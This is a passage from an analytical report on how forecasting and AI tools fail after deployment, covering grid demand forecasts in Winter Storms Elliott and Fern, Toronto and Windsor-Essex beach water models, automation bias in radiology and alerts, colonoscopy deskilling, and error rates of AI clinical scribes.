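PJM attributes its error to a combination of weather and holiday timing that was new to its models. In some areas, the temperature fell 29°F in 12 hours, compared with the previous record of 22°F in 2014. The storm arrived just before Christmas, and Christmas Eve fell on a Saturday for the first time since 2016.

The models' training data ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022. It included three Christmases, one of them in the first year of the pandemic, but no cold as severe as Winter Storm Elliott's. A model can learn from this data that cold raises demand and that holidays lower it, but not what happens when the two coincide. Most of the operators in the federal inquiry expected the holiday to reduce demand, but it did not. At PJM, the lowest demand on December 24 was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years.

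Human judgement also lowered the forecast for December 24. On December 22, PJM's staff raised the forecast for the next day from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW, which was the right direction. Their preliminary forecast for December 24 was 124,000 MW. But on December 23, demand was running below that day's forecast, and they concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so. They lowered the December 24 forecast to 121,723 MW, which increased its error from 5.4% to 7.2%.

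That conclusion was reasonable because PJM's holiday forecasts in earlier years had more often been too high, and the team had changed its methods to correct this. Demand was low that morning because the worst of the cold had not yet reached much of the region.

Wrong weather forecasts explain only some of the eight operators' errors. When some operators reran their models with the actual temperatures, the demand forecasts were still off. FERC and NERC suggest several reasons. When the temperature falls very quickly, heaters run constantly instead of switching on and off. In severe cold, homes with heat pumps also fall back on electric resistance heating, and can use up to four times as much electricity at −10°F as at 32°F. PJM checked national heating statistics and found no large move to electric heating in its region that would explain its error.

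Under the rule in the first section, PJM's failure falls into two categories. PJM could have run the 2014 cold spell through its models to see how they behaved outside their training range, so that weakness was present but untested. The other part of the failure arose with the storm, because PJM's recent records contained nothing like such a fast drop in temperature on a Christmas weekend.

### ERCOT's software upgrade

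The Texas grid operator ERCOT faced the same storm with a new fault in its forecasting software. ERCOT developed its main forecasting models itself and runs them on Itron's software. A new version of that software, with improvements for extreme weather, went live on December 6, 2022. It also changed how the software applied holidays. ERCOT (2023) explains in its review of the storm that this change made the models subtract the usual holiday reduction twice.

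In an invented example, a model predicts 72,000 MW for an ordinary day, and a holiday normally lowers demand by 4%. The correct holiday forecast is 69,120 MW. Subtracting 4% again gives about 66,360 MW, which is almost 2,800 MW too low. The fault has no effect on ordinary days, and there was no major holiday between December 6 and Christmas, so ERCOT could not have detected it from two weeks of accurate forecasts. Running the new version on data from the previous Christmas would probably have exposed it.

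ERCOT's staff noticed the problem in the days before the storm because the forecasts for December 23 and 24 were obviously too low. They switched to two vendor-supplied backup models, whose forecasts were also too low but more accurate than the faulty ones. According to a presentation by an ERCOT forecaster, cited by S&P Global, the General Electric backup system could use only one weather provider. The forecaster thought Itron's models would have had smaller errors if they had been working.

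The weather forecasts were wrong as well. The cold front reached the big cities several hours early, and temperatures fell further than expected. ERCOT says that the discrepancies were "primarily due to a software upgrade", but that explanation is probably too simple. The largest day-ahead error, 8%, was for December 22, but the review describes the double counting as a problem for December 23 and 24. The error for December 23 was about 4%, and the last forecast before December 24 was only 1.5% too low.

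Woodfin (2023), in *Review of Winter Storm Elliott*, told ERCOT's board that the models also had no demand data for such cold from a time when everyone had power. Texas had been colder in February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri, but ERCOT had then ordered large-scale blackouts. Recorded demand reached 69,812 MW, while ERCOT estimates that it would have reached 76,819 MW without the blackouts. A model trained on the recorded figure would underestimate how much electricity people want in extreme cold.

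Itron disputed ERCOT's account. "This was not an issue with the software," its director of forecasting, Frank Monforte, told S&P Global. He believed ERCOT had not had time to test the enhancements thoroughly and had therefore chosen to use other forecasts. General Electric said it was confident in its product and was helping ERCOT configure it properly. It is unclear from the public evidence whether the double counting came from Itron's code or from how ERCOT's models used it. The fault was present on December 6 in either case, and both accounts are consistent with too little testing before the new version went live.

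The low forecasts did not cause blackouts in Texas. Woodfin says ERCOT had prepared for more demand than its models predicted. Its reserves never fell below 4,052 MW, well above the 2,300 MW at which it would have declared an emergency. ERCOT's meteorologists also saw a risk that the usual wind and solar forecasts would be too high, so the control room used deliberately low ones during the worst of the storm. ERCOT has since corrected the holiday fault and planned to seek another backup supplier.

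### The power plants that failed

Forecasting errors were not the main reason people lost power during Elliott. FERC and NERC found that, at the worst moment, unplanned failures during the storm had made 90,500 MW of generation in the eastern US unavailable. Including plants already out of service, the total was over 127,000 MW, or 18% of the expected supply. Operators in the Southeast had to cut off customers with a combined demand of more than 5,400 MW, the largest controlled cut ever recorded on the eastern grid.

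PJM entered December 23 with about 158,000 MW available, enough to cover its forecasting error and still leave about 22,000 MW in reserve at the actual peak of 136,010 MW. But in the 24 hours to 8 a.m. on December 24, it lost nearly 33,000 MW to unplanned failures, about three and a half times that day's forecasting error. PJM had less than an hour's notice, or none, of 92% of these failures. It did not cut off its own customers, but it reduced exports to neighbours that were cutting off theirs.

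Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, and the linked Kentucky utilities LG&E and KU had the lowest average forecast errors for December 24. Staff at both had raised the models' forecasts by hand in case they were too low. Both still had to cut power to some customers during the storm. Santee Cooper cut 86 MW for about 15 minutes.

The low forecasts and the plant outages were connected. Many gas-fired plants had not arranged fuel for the hours when operators called on them to run, and by then there was no gas to buy. A higher forecast could have led operators to call some of them earlier, while gas was still available. It would not have helped plants whose equipment froze or broke down.

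### What an average error hides

PJM's demand forecast missed its 3% error target on only one day between December 1 and December 23, 2022. The forecasting system would have looked good to anyone who checked only the average for those weeks.

An annual average hides a bad day even more thoroughly, as in the first section's ice storm example. If forecasts miss by 1.5% on 364 days and by 9% on one, the average error for the year is 1.52%. The error on that one day would have to be 184% to raise the average to 2%. An operator could fail badly in every major storm and still report a low average error for the year. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who previously worked for regulators in Texas and Washington, told S&P Global that the average was the wrong measure because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". She added that the industry has no standard for forecasting accuracy.

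The measure also treats a 9% overestimate and a 9% underestimate as equal, although a power shortage is usually worse than the cost of unneeded plants. A more useful report would give the largest error in megawatts, its direction, and the average error on the coldest and hottest days. Even those figures would rest on few observations, which is a good reason to hold extra reserves in a storm rather than trust a precise estimate of the model's error.

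### Winter Storm Fern

In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern led to errors in the other direction. On January 22, PJM forecast a peak of about 147,000 MW for the morning of January 27, which would have broken its winter record of about 144,000 MW. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, reports that demand stayed below 140,000 MW in every hour of the storm. The forecast was therefore at least 5% too high.

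PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) gives two main reasons. The first is the weather forecast. PJM had started from the record set a year earlier and added about 2,000 MW for growth in demand and another 2,000 MW for colder weather. But wind-adjusted temperatures on January 27 were 6°F warmer than the January 22 forecast. The weather forecasts remained too cold all week, even a day ahead.

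The second reason is that schools and government offices closed. PJM must publish its forecast for the following day by 1 p.m., but schools tend to announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and demand peaks between 7 and 9 a.m. The announcements have no common source or format, and their effect on demand is hard to estimate in megawatts. PJM adds that remote work has made closures more common. Forecasters had overestimated the holiday reduction in demand during Elliott, while a similar reduction during Fern came from closures that were not on any calendar.

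ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) gives much the same explanation for Texas, but not the size of the error. Clouds kept parts of northern and coastal Texas slightly warmer than expected, so people used less heating, and widespread closures lowered daytime demand. Some overestimation is also normal there. ERCOT told S&P Global in 2023 that its cautious approach usually makes the day-ahead forecast higher than actual demand.

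The forecast for January 27 was made five days ahead, so its error is not directly comparable with the day-ahead errors during Elliott. It still mattered because, to be sure of gas over the weekend, PJM had to choose by 9 a.m. on Friday, January 23, which gas plants it would run until Tuesday morning.

This caution was expensive. Over ten days, PJM's plants received $805 million in uplift, the payments that cover their costs when market prices do not. Romero Luna does not attribute this sum to the forecasting error, and much of it probably had other causes, since PJM had also called plants early because some could not start reliably in severe cold and others might not have found gas. Romero Luna credits PJM's more cautious operation with reducing fuel-related failures, which peaked at about 1,600 MW, compared with about 9,500 MW during Elliott. Gas production also held up much better during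 Fern.

### Data centres and AI forecasts

Data centres complicate forecasting because their electricity use depends less on the weather than a home's does. They can also change the relation between temperature and total demand, which is a change in P(*Y*|*X*) for a model whose only inputs are the weather and the calendar. PJM names data centres, rooftop solar panels and new appliances as reasons to keep retraining its models. Some operators in the federal inquiry said they needed to know where demand was growing and what kind of customer was responsible.

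Some large customers also respond to prices. During Elliott, ERCOT's large flexible customers, which include cryptocurrency mines, cut their use by about 1,400 MW, almost 2% of the Texas peak, when power became expensive. A model without electricity prices among its inputs could not have predicted the cut, and the demand later in its records for those temperatures would be lower than it would have been at normal prices.

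During Fern, ERCOT kept data centres and cryptocurrency facilities informed about conditions on the grid. Neither ERCOT nor PJM lists data centres among the main causes of its forecasting error in that storm. PJM had added 2,000 MW for growth, and its forecasting error was more than 7,000 MW, so most of the error would remain even if there had been no growth.

Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts help utilities. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports savings of $20 million from software that optimises which plants run and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. These results are encouraging and come from systems in use, but they measure money saved, not forecast accuracy. The hourly figure is a maximum, so it describes the best hours, while an annual average can hide the worst ones. Santee Cooper's low error during Winter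 Storm Elliott is not evidence for AI either, because the federal inquiry linked it to the amount staff had added to the forecast by hand.

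## Staff who follow the model, ignore it or lose practice

During Winter Storm Elliott, staff corrections improved demand forecasts at two utilities but made one of PJM's forecasts worse. Many organisations rely on such corrections as the last protection against a bad prediction. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that having a person check the output is not enough if clinicians cannot reliably recognise errors, have no time to question the output, or receive too many recommendations.

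A pilot can hide all of these problems. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions a month and 50 of them are wrong. A project team that catches 80% of the errors during the pilot lets 10 through. If busy staff catch only 20% in production, 40 get through, although the model is as accurate as before. An evaluation of only the pilot's final decisions would have overstated the model's accuracy, because the team had already corrected most of the errors.

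### Toronto's beach forecasts

Toronto samples the water at its beaches every day in summer, and a laboratory counts the *E. coli*, bacteria that come from human and animal faeces. The city treats a beach as unsafe above 100 *E. coli* per 100 millilitres, half the limit in the rest of Ontario. The laboratory result takes about a day, so staff used to set each day's flag from the previous day's sample. This worked at most beaches, where bacteria levels change slowly, but not at Sunnyside and Marie Curtis Park East, where rivers bring in bacteria and the levels change quickly.

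For the 2022 season, the city's public health department paid CA$30,000 for a one-year pilot of a forecasting model at these two beaches. The supplier was Cann Forecast, a Montreal start-up that grew out of a 2016 hackathon. According to The Information's *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022), the city did not invite other bids because officials believed there was no other known supplier. Cann Forecast advertised advisories "that are 90% accurate on average".

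The model combined historical data with current rainfall, temperature, wind and river conditions. The Toronto Star's *Safe for swimming?* (2022) reports that the model's forecast took precedence over the laboratory test, even when the test found high levels of *E. coli*. The department argued that the water might have improved since the sample was taken. The city called the project a pilot, but it was in production in the sense used here because the forecasts decided whether people were told they could swim.

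The Information later compared the forecasts for Sunnyside with the laboratory results for the same days, and the department confirmed the analysis.

| Sunnyside Beach, 94 days in summer 2022 | Model | Previous day's test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe days flagged, out of 50 | 19 | 27 |
| Unsafe days missed | 31 | 23 |
| Sensitivity | 38% | 54% |

The model missed another 15 unsafe days at Marie Curtis. Its accuracy at Sunnyside was far below 90%. Even with no false alarms on the 44 safe days, it would have been right on only 63 of 94 days, or 67%. The advertised figure was an average, and an average over many beaches can be high simply because most of them are nearly always clean. At a beach that is unsafe on 5% of days, predicting "safe" every day would be 95% accurate.

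The old method was also poor at Sunnyside. It repeats the previous day's result, so it misses an unsafe day only when the day before was safe. It missed 23 unsafe days, so the water went from safe to unsafe 23 times and must have gone back to safe about as often. Each time the water became safe again, the old method would have warned people not to use it. Assuming almost no gaps in the daily samples, the method would have been wrong on about half of the 94 days.

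The city therefore had good reason to try something else. The model may even have been right on more days than the old test, if it gave fewer than about 15 false warnings. But it was clearly worse on unsafe days, and missing one exposes people to contaminated water, which is more serious than keeping them from swimming on a safe day.

### Why the staff review made no difference

The department told The Information that its staff made the decisions, and that they reviewed each forecast and "considered any anomalies" before changing a flag. Its spokesperson did not answer when asked whether anyone had ever overruled the model. In the city's published data, the flags at the two beaches never differed from the forecasts.

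It is hard to believe that careful reviewers would have agreed with every forecast in a summer with 46 missed unsafe days, although in principle they could have, and the record would look the same. Some of those days came right after rainstorms, when bacteria levels near sewer outflows are often high. Marie Curtis was once open despite a bacteria count nearly four and a half times the city's limit.

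Shea Brown, who runs a consulting firm on the ethical use of algorithms, called this automation bias and said it happens partly because relying on a computer program lets people shift responsibility. The city's own rule probably contributed too. The department had decided to follow the forecast when it disagreed with the previous day's test, which was the best evidence staff had against a forecast. Reviewers who followed this policy had few grounds for objecting other than the weather and the look of the water.

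Isabel Fleisher noticed the problem within a couple of weeks. She swims near Sunnyside and works for Swim Drink Fish, a group that publishes water quality information. The city was listing the beach as safe on days when its own samples later tested high for *E. coli*, and "the water just looked gross", she told The Information. She kept a spreadsheet of forecasts and test results, and in mid-July she met the project's manager. By her account, he admitted that it was wrong to call water with an *E. coli* level of 400 safe. He did not respond to The Information's request for comment.

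The Toronto Star published her concerns on August 10, when her spreadsheet showed 30 wrong forecasts. The department replied that it did not expect the model to be 100% accurate but called it "a significant improvement" on the traditional test. Five days later, officials discovered that the model had been using faulty weather data for Sunnyside. They corrected the error, but the spokesperson said the correction came too late to affect the overall results.

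It is unclear how many of the misses the faulty weather data caused, because the department did not say when the fault began. The department described the fault only at Sunnyside, so the fault does not explain the misses at Marie Curtis. Throughout the summer, the city received laboratory results that contradicted the forecasts within a day or so of making them, and the repeated contradictions should have led someone to check the inputs before August.

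According to City of Toronto's *About Beach Water Quality*, the city ended the pilot and returned to laboratory tests at all beaches in 2023. In 2024 it was improving the model and hoped to use it in the summer of 2025. Later sources give little sign that it did. City of Toronto's *Beach Water Quality* (2020), last updated in June 2026, describes daily samples and the 24-hour delay, and advises swimmers to stay out for a day or two after heavy rain, but doesn't mention a forecast. Global News' *Heading to the beach this summer?* (2026) also describes monitoring by *E. coli* tests, and quotes the department saying that water quality at the same two beaches still "fluctuates rapidly".

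### What 93% means in Windsor-Essex

Other Ontario health units have the same problem with slow tests. Of the 22 surveyed in *Beach water monitoring practices and challenges in Ontario Public Health units*, 12 named the delay as a major difficulty. Eight trials of predictive models in the province had produced varied results.

Windsor-Essex, in the far southwest of the province, began using a model in 2025. The health unit there samples its beaches only once a week, so a daily forecast could add more than in Toronto. Staff at four beaches measured the temperature and cloudiness of the water each weekday, and the model combined these readings with wind, waves and rainfall to estimate whether the risk was low, moderate or high. A beach closed because of a laboratory result stayed closed whatever the model predicted, a safeguard that Toronto had given up.

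Windsor-Essex County Health Unit's *2025 Predictive Modeling Program Evaluation* (2026) compared 55 predictions with water samples and rated the validity of 93% of the predictions "optimal" or "moderate". The table gives the evaluation's definitions of these ratings.

| Actual *E. coli* per 100 ml | Low risk predicted | Moderate risk predicted | High risk predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 (open) | Optimal | Moderate | Poor |
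| 201 to 999 (warning) | No rating given | Optimal | Moderate |
| 1,000 or more (closed) | Poor | Moderate | Optimal |

Only 21 of the 55 predictions, or 38%, matched the actual category. Another 30 were rated moderate and four poor. The 93% is easy to reach because a prediction of "moderate risk" is never rated poor, so predicting "moderate" every day, without using any water or weather data, would have scored 100%.

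The figure also does not give the share of unsafe days that the model caught. The evaluation does not give the number of samples, out of 55, that were above the limit of 200. It also has no rating for days when the model predicted low risk but a warning was needed, the kind of error that mattered most in Toronto. It does report five cases in which the model underestimated the risk, apparently among the 30 moderate ones.

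The published totals fit very different results. If the five underestimates were all closure days with a moderate prediction, and the four poor ratings were all clean days with a high prediction, the public got some kind of warning on every unsafe day. But if the five were warning days with a low prediction, the four were closure days with a low prediction, and the other 46 samples were all clean, the model flagged no unsafe days.

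The second possibility is very unlikely, because predicted and measured levels had a correlation of 0.46 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The health unit also says it wants to reduce overestimates, which suggests these were the more common error. Still, a three-by-three table of counts would have settled the question, and the health unit must already have the numbers.

Sarnia News Today's *Improved beach monitoring system successful in 2025* (2026) quotes an environmental health manager as saying that "the validation for the model is very accurate". All seven regularly sampled beaches joined the programme in 2026. According to Windsor-Essex County Health Unit's *Predictive Modeling Program Expanded to Pelee Island’s East Park Beach* (2026), the health unit then added a beach on an island that is accessible only by ferry and is not part of the weekly sampling. A forecast is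 especially useful there, but staff will have no routine test results with which to check or overrule it.

The 2025 forecasts could probably have misled only a few people, since none of the 18 beachgoers in the health unit's survey had heard of them. The daily measurements were a burden for beach operators. Of the three who answered another survey, two were unsure about continuing, mainly because of staffing, and one admitted to missing some submissions.

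### Radiologists who accept wrong suggestions

Toronto's flags show that staff did not correct the model, but not whether this was because of misplaced trust or the city's policy. Experiments can distinguish the two by deliberately giving people wrong advice that they are free to reject.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

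| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The inexperienced ones would have done better by copying the supposed AI, which was right in 28 of 40 cases (70%). Their own accuracy over the same mix of right and wrong suggestions works out at roughly 62%.

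The first ten suggestions were good, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before it started making mistakes, as a successful pilot would. Unlike in a clinic, no patient depended on the answers, and a product that was wrong on 30% of images would probably not stay in use for long. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones but doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone, so part of each gap may be the benefit of good advice.

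Training does not seem to stop staff from following a model's wrong advice. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when a language model gave them incorrect recommendations, even though they had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. A confidently worded wrong answer reads much like a correct one, which is also why staff can easily approve AI-written notes that contain errors.

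A model that is right most of the time can help more patients than it harms, even if doctors rarely catch its mistakes, so these results do not mean that AI makes doctors worse overall. In the Swedish MASAI trial, women whose radiologists had AI support had no more cancers between screenings than women whose radiologists did not. But if doctors rarely catch the model's mistakes, a hospital can't count them as independent second readers when it estimates how many of those mistakes will reach patients.

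### Alerts that staff override

The more familiar problem with alerts is that staff ignore them. The best measurements concern warnings about drug allergies and interactions, which have appeared on doctors' screens for decades and mostly follow fixed rules. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of the research, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings.

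Staff may have good reason to override many alerts. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, counted 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians had overridden 52.6%. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate. The others are a concern, and the override rate alone would not have shown how many there were.

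The same difficulty applies to predictive models with many false alarms. Suppose 12 of every 100 alerts are correct, as with Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan, and two nurses each dismiss 88. One examines the right 12 patients. The other has stopped reading the alerts and picks 12 at random, so only one or two of those patients will have sepsis. Both nurses have an override rate of 88%. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* sensibly recommends that hospitals monitor override rates after launch, but they would need to measure the rate separately for alerts that turned out to be correct.

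In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the causes of alert fatigue among 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. If that effect compounds, they are only about a quarter as likely to accept a reminder that arrives with four others as one that arrives alone. Clinicians were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats.

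This was an observational study, and patients who set off many reminders tend to have complicated illnesses. A doctor may reasonably put off a routine vaccination for someone who has come in with chest pain. Even so, the study suggests how several good pilots can add up to a bad system. Each project tests its own alert on staff who are not yet receiving the others, so once a hospital has adopted five, each alert competes for attention with four that were absent from its trial.

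None of these rates come from machine-learning models, so they are only a rough guide to how often staff ignore a sepsis score. Hospitals' software records whether someone dismissed an alert, but not whether they had read it or had already seen the patient. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, still lists how to measure alert fatigue, over-reliance and loss of skill among the questions for future research.

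### Colonoscopy without the AI

People who use a tool every day may also become worse at working without it. This matters when the software is unavailable. It can also weaken human checks on its output when the software is running, because a doctor needs the skill to see what the software has missed.

The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the video as the doctor watches. Once the centres had introduced the AI, the appointment date determined whether it was switched on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

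In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

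This observational study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so anything else that changed at the turn of the year could have contributed to the result. For example, the number of examinations, including AI-assisted ones, rose by about three quarters, from 795 to 1,382, and doctors in a hurry may find fewer adenomas.

The AI-assisted examinations give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a higher rate than in examinations without the AI in the same months but lower than in those done without it in the months before. If the only change had been that doctors lost skill when the AI was off, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the workload affected everyone. Doctors may also have searched less carefully in all their examinations, with the AI making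 up for only part of the loss.

Three months seems short for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. A change of habit is more plausible. For example, doctors may have started waiting for the software to mark something and so looked around the screen less. Such a habit might be easy to reverse. To find out, researchers could give the AI to some doctors, chosen at random, and then test all the doctors without it at intervals. Until then, the Polish result is rather weak evidence of how much AI reduces unassisted performance, but it is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring it.

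### What clinicians are asked to do after launch

Doctors and nurses are well placed to notice when a model starts to fail, as the Michigan nurses did with the sepsis alerts in 2020, but few projects seem to give them a formal way to do so. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

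Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than the evidence. Twelve studies is a small number, and a hospital may have had a committee or a telephone line for complaints that the researchers did not think worth describing. The finding is stronger evidence of what developers and researchers consider part of the project. As a remedy, the review proposes a six-point checklist that covers design through maintenance.

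Published guidance has the same gap. Evans (2026) examined 32 publications on how to develop and evaluate decision support software that learns from data. Nine made no recommendations about involving health professionals. The recommendations in the other 23 covered most stages of a system's life, but not surveillance after launch. A hospital that follows such guidance could consult its doctors at length about a model's design but have no plan for getting their feedback once the model is in use.

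*Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes that clinicians make their own judgement before they see the model's, or at the same time, and that hospitals treat disagreement as a warning. A second opinion is most valuable when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If a doctor and a model are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1%. If the doctor accepts half of the model's errors, both are wrong in more than 5%. The paper recommends that hospitals track how often this happens and investigate if it becomes more common.

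Asking staff for an independent judgement takes time, which is often what the software was supposed to save. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told The Information that vendors sell such tools on the promise of full automation and then point to fine print that rules out relying on them alone. Proper oversight, he said, "would negate the cost savings" that buyers had hoped for. A hospital could reduce the time needed by asking for a first judgement on only a random sample of cases. Toronto could have had its staff write down which flag they would choose before they opened the forecast, and compared both with the laboratory result the next day.

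## Language models in clinical notes and consultations

A language model's mistakes are harder to count than a beach forecast's. Toronto's laboratory results showed within a day or so whether a forecast was right, but no later test shows whether a medical note is right. The main check is the clinician who reads and signs it.

### How scribes and advice tools work

An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model condenses it into a structured note with the patient's account, the examination, the diagnosis and the plan. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* contrasts this with dictation, in which software types out what a doctor deliberately says. A scribe also has to interpret the conversation, so it can leave things out, attribute a remark to the wrong person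 or invent something.

The same review describes research on 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI scribe. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time.

In AI Consult, a decision-support tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, the record system sends the clinician's notes to a language model each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. The prompt includes local guidelines and examples of good answers. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow offers a comment the clinician can open, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still keep the original plan.

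Exam-style scores are a poor guide to how well language models will handle clinical notes or consultations. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models matched general physicians on written tests. But an exam question already contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas in a clinic somebody has to ask the right questions and type in the answers. Exams also don't test a scribe's main task, deciding what belongs in the record. A model that can name the right drug for an infection may still write down the wrong one after a doctor has mentioned two.

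### Invented and missing details

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, in which doctors checked almost 13,000 sentences of clinical notes written by a language model. They found invented content in 1.47% of them, and 3.45% of the transcript sentences contained something the notes wrongly omitted. If each note sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing invented content, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain some.

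The most detailed evidence on current products comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Most of the consultations came from existing UK and US research collections, some with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote the other 40. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, which were then filtered for importance. Two other AI reviews tried to refute each remaining candidate, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 177 notes (31.3%).

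Many of the errors concerned allergies, medication or the patient's identity. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash as if the clinician had examined it. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have supplied names and dates in a hospital. Excluding errors in identity and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

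A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The physician also checked a sample of nine candidate errors that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine to be real failures, so the strict count probably misses some genuine errors. Fox and colleagues then changed only the AI reviewers' instructions. The reviewers confirmed 9.3% of a sample of candidates under the strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard.

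A buyer therefore can't compare two vendors' error rates unless both used the same method. Human notes are a useful baseline, but the evidence on how AI notes compare with them is also mixed. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which 31% of the vendor's AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits contained invented content. They also cite a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, in which blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality.

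Results can also differ between patient groups. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that, across 710 emergency visits, one AI scribe's notes were about as good as human scribes' for adults but worse for children. A pilot with only adult patients would not have shown this difference.

### Ontario approved scribes that had failed its tests

In Ontario, evaluators found serious errors before launch, but these hardly affected which products the province approved. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave vendors two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the products' notes with the recordings. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), all 20 approved products made errors. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.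 Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one note.

Note accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. A vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so it could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Supply Ontario did not ask for a live demonstration, so it could not rule out that a vendor had run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

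Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) dates the tests to before Ontario recommended the scribes in 2024, while the audit dates the purchasing arrangement to April 2025. By either account, the tested versions are more than a year and a half old. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often a product makes errors in practice, but they were enough to justify further testing before approval.

According to CP24 (2026), the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that "doctors make any final decisions on prescribing medications". But Ontario did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked the notes. The Auditor General recommended that the software require this confirmation. A mandatory tick box would at least make the duty clear, but it could not show that the doctor had read the note.

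### What doctors catch when they review a draft

The strongest trial of AI scribes measured doctors' time and wellbeing better than it measured errors. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX, a rival called Nabla, or no scribe. HealthDay's *AI-Based Ambient Scribes May Reduce Physician Documentation Time, Burnout* reports that Nabla cut time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while the 1.7% fall with DAX was not statistically significant. Doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. There was one mild adverse event.

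Those ratings include only the errors that doctors noticed. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. A wrong pronoun is visible on the page, but to notice an omission, a doctor has to remember what the patient said, perhaps after seeing several other patients. Checking thoroughly for omissions uses up some of the time the scribe saved.

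Checking notes with a second AI model doesn't readily solve the problem either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models used this way were close to chance at detecting omissions.

Doctors may also review drafts faster as they get used to them, but no one seems to have published a measurement of this. The nearest evidence is a vendor's comparison, cited by Fox and colleagues, based on 385 consultations. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%. The automated reviewer may have been too strict, but the gap suggests that people can miss many errors even when checking notes is their assigned task. Hospitals could measure the effect of habit by timing reviews and planting known errors in test notes during a doctor's first week and again in the sixth month.

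### Errors copied into later notes

An error that the first doctor misses can spread to later records. For example, another clinician may copy an invented allergy into the next note, and a language model may later include it in a summary of the patient's history. The allergy then appears in several documents, which makes it look better supported than it is.

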